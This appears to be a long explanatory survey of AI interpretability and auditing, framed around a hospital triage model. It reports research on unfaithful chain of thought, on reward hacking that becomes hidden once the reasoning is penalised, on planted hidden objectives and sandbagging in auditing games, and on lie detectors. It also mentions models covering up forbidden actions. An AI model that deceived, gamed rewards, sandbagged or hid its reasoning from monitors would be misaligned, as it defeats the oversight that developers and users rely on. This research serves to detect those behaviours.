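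An explanation that beats a random network may still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. If every patient with chest pain in the test data is over 60, "the model responds to chest pain" and "the model responds to age" will both fit the model's ratings. Testing the model on a 30-year-old with chest pain will help distinguish them, while adding more patients like those already in the data won't. Redundant mechanisms are harder to separate, since researchers may not know which intervention would separate them. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one candidate either. In studies of toy networks, many incompatible circuits remained after researchers had selected for both faithfulness and small size.

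Méloux and colleagues don't deny that a network performs one definite calculation and so has one true explanation, but they point out that the evidence still has to show which explanation that is. When it doesn't, they want researchers to report all the explanations that fit. This may be enough for the hospital, which needn't choose between them if they all imply that surnames don't affect the rating.

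### A proof about feature attribution

Some methods have a limit that better statistics can't remove. Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the case in question with a baseline, such as an average patient. Both have two properties that look sensible:

- Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for the baseline.
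- Linearity means that if the model just adds up a separate function of each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own function.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with these properties can't reliably show how the output would change if an input were slightly different, which is often what people want to know.

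The problem arises even in a model with one input. Suppose an urgency score depends only on temperature, the patient's temperature is 39°C, and the baseline is 37°C. Completeness requires the contribution of temperature to equal score(39) − score(37). The table gives four possible models, each linear between the points shown.

| Model | Score at 37° | at 38° | at 39° | at 40° | Contribution at 39° | Effect of a slightly higher fever |
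|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Score rises |
| B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Score falls |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | No change |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Score falls |

Temperature has a contribution of 2 in each of the first three models, but a higher fever affects their scores differently. A nurse who took the contribution to mean that more fever would raise the score would be right only about model A. In model D, temperature has a contribution of zero, although the score depends only on temperature.

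The theorem assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of inputs the user is asking about, as 37 does if the question concerns temperatures near 39. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the patient doesn't limit its behaviour further away. Moderately sized neural networks meet the second condition, but purely linear models don't, and for them attribution gives the right answer.

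Now let a user guess from the contribution whether the score is rising or falling near the patient. Under these assumptions,

(guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model) + (guaranteed chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

A coin toss has a 0.5 chance of being right in each case, so it already reaches the limit. "Guaranteed" refers to the worst model in each group, and real networks might be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight real datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were little better than guessing for predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

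Attribution can still answer other questions, such as how a patient's score differs from the average. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) offers a partial solution for correlated inputs. It proves that scoring inputs one at a time can fail even for very simple functions, but that scoring groups of inputs can succeed. This makes sense for text, where "no" and "pain" mean little separately.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about the effect of changing an input by changing it and running the model again, many times if necessary. The hospital can find out whether surnames affect its ratings by changing the surnames, as in a black-box audit.

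### Asking the model

A language model can also explain itself in words, and its explanations are usually very plausible. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced features through Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out that the last digit must be 5. Together these gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

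Claude's explanation of its arithmetic can differ from its actual method without being a lie. Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it learned to do arithmetic by being trained to produce correct answers, and nothing in training forced the explanation to match the method. The triage model's sentence about a heavy meal could likewise have come from its training text, which contains many sentences in which doctors justify their decisions.

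A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it before the answer, so it can be one of the causes of the answer, though it isn't always. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers could see it computing the square root of 64, as it wrote. When another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude can't easily calculate, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation.

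In a third case, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards, divided 4 by 5 and reported a cosine of 0.8. The true value is about 0.755. When the researchers varied the suggestion, Claude's reasoning still led to whatever answer the user had proposed. In the square root problem, Claude reached the right answer regardless of the suggestion.

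### Do models mention what influenced them?

Researchers can run a similar test without looking inside the model. They ask a question twice, once with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, often left hints they had used out of that chain of thought.

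*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write their reasoning separately from the answer for the user. When a hint had influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases and nowhere in 11.8%. A nurse who saw only the final answer would therefore have missed the hint's influence about two times in three, and an auditor who also read the reasoning would have missed it about one time in eight.

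Models also give unfaithful reasons when no artificial hint has been planted. Researchers can ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then swap the rivers and ask again. A model that answers "yes" both times, with a plausible argument for each, can't have reached both answers by comparing the lengths. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions like this on standard benchmarks. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

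Another approach is to cut the model's written reasoning short, reword it or insert a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often gave the right answer anyway, which suggests that they hadn't needed all of the text. But a model might also have noticed the mistake and corrected for it. Some critics add that all such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, and only indirectly how it works inside. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier work that altered reasoning in this way concluded that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good score on mathematics problems is weak evidence of faithfulness in triage.

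### How training can spoil written reasoning

Even imperfect reasoning can be very useful to a monitor, a second model that reads it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes how GPT-4o caught reward hacking by reading the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, during programming tasks. Reading the reasoning can work far better than watching only the model's actions. Developers might then want to lower the model's reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. OpenAI found that a little of this training could improve the model. More of it increases the model's incentive to cheat without writing down the plan.

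Suppose, for example, that cheating always passes the tests and earns 1 point, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time and earns 0.3 points on average. The monitor deducts 1 point for cheating that is planned openly.

| What the model does | Average reward without the monitor | Average reward with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 | 0 |
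| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Training favors silent cheating over open cheating only when the monitor is used, because silent cheating then earns the most reward. The model can learn this without deciding to deceive anyone, because if it sometimes leaves the plan out by chance, training will make those episodes more common.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by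 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted only the suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning grew from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable Google run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

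Training can distort a model's written reasoning even when the reasoning isn't graded. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a habit that training rewards in answers, such as never mentioning a shortcut, can spread to the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this among several threats and adds another, a reward that doesn't match what the developers want. A model that is rewarded for something its developers would object to may learn to leave it out of its reasoning.

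### Why rely on it anyway?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, makes the case for reading models' reasoning and calls it a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Its main argument is that a model may be unable to do some hard tasks without writing its reasoning down. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it must produce a token. If a problem needs a longer sequence, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in, and a monitor can read them too.

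This argument doesn't require the reasoning to be faithful in every detail. Planning a long cyberattack would probably take a lot of written reasoning, and a monitor needs to recognise only some of it. The argument is much weaker for the hospital, where a model can choose a triage rating in a single step. A bias against certain surnames could therefore affect the rating without appearing in the text.

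Researchers have since tried to measure monitorability, or how well a monitor can work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score written reasoning on legibility (whether people can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes what a reader would need to reach the same answer). It reports that current models are typically monitorable on tasks that require written reasoning. These scores describe a model's ordinary behaviour, so they wouldn't expose a model that wrote misleading reasoning only when it was concealing something.

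A stricter measure is how much the reasoning helps a monitor predict behaviour:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty given the prompt − uncertainty given the prompt and the reasoning

If a model cheats on 20% of attempts at a task, a monitor that sees only the prompt has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether the model cheated on a given attempt, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The model's reasoning can remove all of this uncertainty if it always reveals the cheating, or none if it reads the same whether or not the model cheats, however sensible it looks. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats this lack of information as the most serious monitoring failure, because no monitor can make up for it. Monitoring can also fail because nobody can follow the text, or because the monitor draws the wrong conclusion from clear text.

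*Monitorability Is Trainable* also reports that developers can train models to be more monitorable, including models that have become less so. No one yet knows how well the improvement survives further training or attempts to evade monitoring. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* advises against training on its own scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor. A developer who trains for monitorability therefore needs a separate test, such as planted hints, to check that the training worked.

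### What would end it

Monitoring would lose most of its value if models could do dangerous tasks without writing down their reasoning, and they are getting better at this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* says that recent frontier models can already do enough without written reasoning to cast doubt on the future of monitoring. Developers could also switch to latent reasoning, in which a model passes lists of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. The model could then carry out a long calculation with no text for a monitor to read.

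A model that can control what it writes in its reasoning poses a different risk, because the reasoning could stay fluent and relevant while leaving out whatever a monitor looks for. Researchers measure this control by instructing models to keep certain things out of their reasoning or write it in a certain way. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on such a test than all the models current in October 2026. The test didn't exist yet when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

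*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that a safety case that relies on a model's written reasoning has to include tests of what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. Testers can make the model answer immediately and see which dangerous tasks it still completes.

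## Do audits find behaviour hidden in a model?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, so auditors need other ways to find hidden flaws. Nobody knows what flaws an ordinary model has, so to test how often these methods work, researchers plant a flaw in a model and see whether auditors find it. Auditors have found one such flaw in 90 minutes, but they have also missed others completely and reported flaws in models that had none.

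Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted flaw a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other species. In an auditing game, a red team trains the flaw into the model and a blue team searches for it without being told what it is. The red team or a referee then grades the blue team's report against the planted flaw. A hospital could test its own auditors by having one group of engineers build a triage model that gives patients with certain surnames lower priority, then asking another group what is wrong with it.

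### Four teams and a model that liked chocolate

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how their red team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, which was to do whatever would score highly with reward models, the stand-ins for human raters during training. The red team worked in three steps:

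1. They trained the model on documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models make. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors.
3. They trained it never to admit why it behaved this way.

The model also exploited the five errors that the red team had left out of the second step. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so this is good evidence that the model had learned a general aim and not just 47 separate habits.

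Four blue teams then investigated, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After the teams had searched freely for a while, the organisers told each one about one of the 52 habits and asked what caused it and which other habits had the same cause. The three teams that answered correctly could all search a sample of the training data, and the fourth could not. The three made their breakthrough when they found the few documents about reward models' errors. They could then read the list of habits in those documents or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

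The fastest team needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until they found one that responded to the incriminating documents. The researchers later entered the same sentence into an ordinary search engine that ranked the training documents by similarity of meaning. It found the incriminating documents equally well, so the autoencoder may not have extracted a secret from the model.

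The autoencoder did better when the auditor started from the odd behaviour itself, such as a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching for documents similar to the recipe finds only other recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote it were related to reward models' errors, and the researchers showed, by switching these features on and off, that they caused the model to add chocolate.

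Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about which team's methods were best, because only four teams took part. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and a real flaw may not have a handful of documents that explain it.

Conversation alone revealed less in a replication on another model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective. Asking the original model for the user's next message instead of the assistant's revealed something about reward models' errors in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a description of a strangely behaving assistant did so in 11.4%. In the replication, both prompts almost never worked once the model had learned to conceal its objective. One sparse autoencoder feature was active when the model exploited the errors, but it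 also responded to chemistry. The researchers didn't run an auditing game with this model, so they were unsure whether finding the feature would help auditors uncover the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since used an automated version of the game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words. Agents with these autoencoders did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data that had been decisive for the human teams.

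### Eleven thousand audits

Human teams can't repeat an audit of the same model, because they know the answer after the first time. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model agent to investigate 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter the user in nearly every answer. Others misbehave only in certain situations, for example by favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or by giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

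The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document training used 40,000 fictional documents about tests in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder method gave the model examples of keeping quiet, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining these methods produced 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before the models were trained not to confess, those trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on transcripts on about 9%. After the stronger method, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

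The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to reduce its findings to ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

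| Tools available to the investigator | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and any one of these three, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and summaries of test conversations run by another agent, Petri | 30.9% |
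| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box methods. In text completion, the investigator gives the model the start of a raw text, with no user or assistant turns, and sees how the model continues it. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. These tools helped a great deal when a helper model wrote many varied inputs for the investigator, but none of them helped when the investigator had to write its own.

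Most of this gain came from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% of audits of these models after the milder training against confessing and in 82.6% after the stronger. The average over all 56 models was 58.0%, so the average for models trained on transcripts must have been only about 31%. A model trained on raw documents about its own behaviour is likely to write similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool's high score may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

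The effect of white-box tools also depends on how the model was trained. In the easiest group, trained on documents with the milder concealment, five white-box tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% on average. For models trained on transcripts with the milder concealment, the tools changed the rate by less than a percentage point. For models given the stronger concealment training, they lowered it by between three and four points. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

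### What ten guesses mean

The investigator gets ten guesses per model and succeeds if any one of them is right, which makes success easier. An investigator that learned nothing about a model could list ten different flaws that language models often have. If each had a 3% chance of being the planted one, the list would be right 30% of the time. Comparisons between tools are still fair because every tool got ten guesses, but a 58% success rate doesn't mean that the investigator could say what was wrong with 58% of the models. A hospital that received its report would have ten suspected flaws to check, and at least nine of them might not exist.

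Every model in AuditBench also has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a sound model. Some of the extra guesses may even be correct, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the flaws the original model already had. An investigator that found one of those would get no credit for it.

### When the evidence is there and the auditor misses it

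Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator didn't turn it into a correct guess. The researchers call this problem the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator often didn't use the tool. In two-thirds of the audits where it could use text completion without a helper, it never used it.

Other tools misled the investigator. Honesty steering adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. The steered models often produced false admissions of faults, and the investigator wasted effort pursuing them. With summaries from Petri, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it found a behaviour about animal welfare in only 37 of 64, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and explored less.

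Sometimes the investigator saw the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One group of models cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The features were more useful for another behaviour, hostility to AI regulation. Features about regulation led the investigator to ask about specific laws, and it found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits of one model, compared with 1 of 16 without the features.

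A better investigator might close some of this gap. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and the researchers expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. A better investigator would help with tools whose output contains the answer, but not if the behaviour never showed up in the evidence.

In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tried another kind of white-box evidence, comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning to find those behind the new behaviour. Their test models included some with backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger) and some that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task. They report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in such models. The comparison needs a version of the model from before the flaw, so it works better for flaws that arise in a separate last stage of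 training than for flaws that build up throughout training.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Such a model could score poorly on a test of dangerous abilities that it still has.

### Models that underperform on purpose

Sandbagging is researchers' term for a model hiding what it can do. Sandbagging threatens any safety case that rests on a model being unable to cause harm. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI.

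Their red team made five models for the main game. Two sandbagged on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which the referee could use to verify that they could do better. The other three were benign, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives or switching languages, to tempt the blue team into false accusations. The blue team had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 with training allowed. The table shows its verdicts.

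| Model | Truth | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | Benign | Sandbagging |
| Oak | Sandbagging | Sandbagging | Benign |
| Maple | Benign | Sandbagging | Benign |
| Baobab | Benign | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Yew | Benign | Sandbagging | Sandbagging |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get an average of 2.5 right. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom add that the first report called one of the sandbagging models "the only model that should be deployed".

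The blue team could not identify the sandbagging models by reading their answers because the red team had trained these models to imitate a weaker one, so their mistakes looked natural. In an earlier practice game, a model that had learned from instructions to underperform made obviously deliberate mistakes, and the blue team caught it easily.

Probes for deception were more promising. They correctly gave Cedar high scores on several tests. But they also responded to double negatives, which made the benign Baobab look deceptive, and they didn't work at all on Oak. Taylor and Bloom still don't know why. The blue team found the probes' results hard to trust because some were wrong and the team couldn't tell which during the game.

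The most effective method was to train each model on a single correct answer to a test question. This restored the full ability of every sandbagging model, though the blue team ran out of time to try it on one of the tests where Oak was underperforming. It was still a poor way to detect sandbagging, because benign models sometimes improved too. Removing sandbagging is therefore easier than detecting it. A tester who only needs to know what a model can do could train it this way before every test, without deciding whether it was sandbagging. But the training has to use the same kind of task. Training on tasks where the models weren't sandbagging generally didn't restore their performance on the tasks where they were, and for many dangerous tasks nobody has a correct answer to train on.

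The game may have been too hard or too easy to represent real sandbagging. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work out when to do so, and might reveal this in its written reasoning. It might also resist the training that worked well here. Taylor and Bloom think that their models probably had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, and that a password-locked model is hard to distinguish in principle from a benign one that performs better with the right prompt.

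The study was also too small to estimate a detection rate. Including the practice game, it had one blue team and ten models, only four of which were sandbagging. Even if the blue team had caught all four, the researchers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that its detection rate was above 47% (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### Lie detectors

A reliable lie detector would make audits much simpler, since the auditor could ask the model about its flaws and check the answer. Researchers have built detectors that work very well on the kinds of lie they were trained on but badly on others.

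Liars' Bench, by Kretschmar and colleagues (2025), is a benchmark for methods of detecting lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven datasets that differ in what the lie is about and why the model tells it. According to a summary in *Literature Review*, a post on a research blog, Kretschmar and colleagues tried asking another model to judge, asking the model itself, and probing its activations, and all three methods generalised poorly from one kind of lie to another.

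One possible explanation was that the detectors had learned from lies somebody else had written. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, therefore collected lies that models themselves told under pressure, in 12 kinds of situation. They first asked each question neutrally to find out what the model believed, then asked again with a reason to lie. They fine-tuned models to recognise their own lies and measured the result using AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other kinds, hardly better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging.

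Simply asking worked much better with a large model, Qwen3-235B, which scored 0.98 to 0.99 without special training. But the researchers had prompted the lies, and the motive for lying was often visible in the transcript. A model with a hidden aim might not give such clues.

The design of a test can also make a detector look better than it is. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained probes to detect sandbagging from the text of models' answers. The probes caught 89% of cases when the test mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when all the answers came from the same model. They had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, and could even separate two sets of honest answers if these came from different models.

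A model trained to repeat a falsehood in such tests may have come to believe it, in which case a detector that finds no sign of lying is correct. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that existing model organisms often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret. They made 13 new model organisms and checked what each believed by reading its written reasoning. Detectors that read activations did much worse on these than on models that had only been told to lie.

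### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

All these experiments measure how well auditors find flaws that researchers planted. A hospital wants to know about flaws that nobody planted, and the results apply to those only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

Natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short period of narrow training, which leaves traces that tools can detect. Earlier work showed that the average difference in a model's activations before and after such training can reveal what the training was about, even on unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually over months of varied training may leave no such trace. On the other hand, red teams train their models to hide the planted flaw, while many natural flaws are not hidden. For example, a triage model that had absorbed a bias from old hospital records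 would not have been trained to deny it.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) tested how much the planting method matters, using medical biases much like those the hospital fears. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, aggressive treatment if the patient was young, or a low dose if the patient was Asian. They argue that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour but otherwise resemble the original model in what it knows, how well it converses, and how natural its reasoning and activations look.

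Many existing model organisms don't pass this test. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small models from an earlier study, whose creators had taught them a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training used examples of the right answer. Wang and colleagues retrained the models with preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer in a pair. Both versions learned the rule, but the retrained ones conversed better and reasoned more like the original model. The researchers also tested the logit lens, which reads a model's favoured tokens at a middle layer. Its ability to help an agent recover the rule improved most on the retrained models that had regained the most general ability. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76).

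A researcher who tested the logit lens only on the damaged models might therefore have dismissed it. But making the models more realistic doesn't always make a flaw easier to see. Wang and colleagues had an agent audit 163 of their medical models, all of which showed the planted bias reliably. Among the models with the racial bias, the Jacobian lens, another white-box tool, revealed more about the bias in those with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). Among the models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that conversed more like the original model (−0.40). No simple correction would turn a success rate on unrealistic models into one for realistic models.

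The best tool also depended on the bias. All three white-box tools tested helped the agent find the racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding the age bias. Black-box auditing worked best on models that often mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. This correlation was 0.79, the strongest in the medical experiments. It is unsurprising, since an agent can read the bias directly in a phrase such as "because the patient is Asian".

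Wang and colleagues describe the link between realism and the tools' success as a correlation, and don't show that one causes the other. They do offer a cheap way to make model organisms more realistic, which is to move the parameters part of the way back to where they started:

new parameters = (1 − *q*) × original parameters + *q* × parameters after planting the flaw

With *q* = 1 the model keeps the full planted behaviour, and with *q* = 0 it is the original model again. In one model with the age bias, reducing *q* to 0.8 moved the model's medical accuracy back towards the original's without weakening the bias. This makes the model more like one that a hospital might buy. Nobody can yet check whether its bias is like a natural one, because that would require a collection of natural biases found by independent means.

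### Audits before release

Developers have begun to examine a model's internals when they audit it before release, which gives some evidence about natural flaws. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in such an audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The tool helped to explain the model's Russian answers and detected suspicions of being tested that the model had not written down. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods. Anthropic also ran the tool on real conversations that users had agreed to share and found signs of suspicion in less than 1% of them, so the tool doesn't report suspicion everywhere.

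Anyone who chatted with Opus 4.6 could see its Russian answers, and its internals helped to explain them. Researchers commonly use internals this way, to explain behaviour that people have already seen. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards current safety work, including investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In such cases, investigators can use the model's activations to help work out what drove its decision. Their task is easier than a blue team's because they already know which behaviour to explain.

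The change of direction also reflects a worry that models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful to monitors than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, auditors will depend more on activations, and AuditBench's results suggest that white-box tools will need to improve for that to work.

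System cards report what an audit found. These findings are valuable because the flaws weren't planted deliberately, but they can't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many flaws the audit missed. Auditing games give a success rate, but only for planted flaws. A developer who wanted both kinds of evidence could plant several flaws in copies of a new model just before release, then give the same auditors those copies, the real model and some copies with harmless changes.

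### Finding a flaw and certifying its absence

An auditor who reports a flaw can prove it with an example. If a sparse autoencoder feature leads an auditor to suspect that a triage model responds to surnames, and changing the surnames changes the ratings, the test demonstrates the flaw even if the feature was not a reliable clue. A tool that produces a correct lead one time in ten can therefore be worth using, as long as the leads are easy to check.

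An auditor who reports no flaw has no such example to show, and the report is only as good as the method's detection rate. Suppose one model in ten has a certain kind of flaw, and the audit never accuses a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there anyway is

0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ [0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9]

where *d* is the share of such flaws that the audit detects. At 58%, the rate of the best tool in AuditBench, a clean audit lowers the chance from 10% to 4.5%. At 22%, which was the average over all tools in the hardest group, it lowers it only to 8%. These figures are generous, because they treat a success with ten guesses as a definite detection.

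Repeating an audit finds fewer new flaws than independent attempts would, because the same investigator with the same tools tends to miss the same flaws. If every audit had an independent 58% chance of success, three in a row would miss only 7% of flaws. With chat alone, the investigator almost always found the behaviour about animal welfare. It rarely found the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, because nothing unusual happened until a user claimed to work there. User sampling with a helper model found that favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of some models, because those models wrote messages from users who said they were from Anthropic. After a clean result, trying a different kind of tool is therefore usually more useful than repeating the audit with the same one.

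Certifying that a model lacks a specific flaw is more realistic than certifying that it has no flaws at all. A hospital worried that its triage model treats patients differently by surname could have engineers train that bias into copies of the model, at different strengths and by different methods, and mix them with unbiased copies. If auditors found the bias in 59 out of 59 biased copies, the hospital could be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of biases like the planted ones (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05), provided the copies were a fair sample of such biases. It would also need to check that the auditors rarely reported bias in the unbiased copies. A clean audit of the real model would then be good evidence that it has no surname bias of that kind, but the hospital would have to repeat the exercise for age bias, sex bias and every other flaw it could think of.

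## How much access do auditors need, and how much do they get?

A hospital would need its triage model's parameters to train a surname bias into copies of the model. If it rents the model over the internet, it doesn't have them, and an auditor it hires usually won't either. Auditors want more access than this, but developers resist giving it. Recent experiments suggest that how much access auditors need depends on what they are looking for.

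### The case for deeper access

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, because they can calculate, rather than guess, which change to an input would push the output towards a failure. They can also study the model's activations and fine-tune it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An auditor who read that raters had preferred a reassuring tone, for example, would know to check whether the triage model plays down symptoms.

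Records are especially useful after something has gone wrong. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system where doctors follow up abnormal test results too late, often after using an AI assistant to draft their notes. To find out whether the assistant contributed, investigators need to know which version was running, how it was configured and who approved it. Organisations often keep these details across emails, configuration files and software tools. The paper instead proposes an audit trail, a time-stamped record of technical changes and approvals that reveals any later tampering. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but lawmakers postponed this requirement along with the others for high-risk systems.

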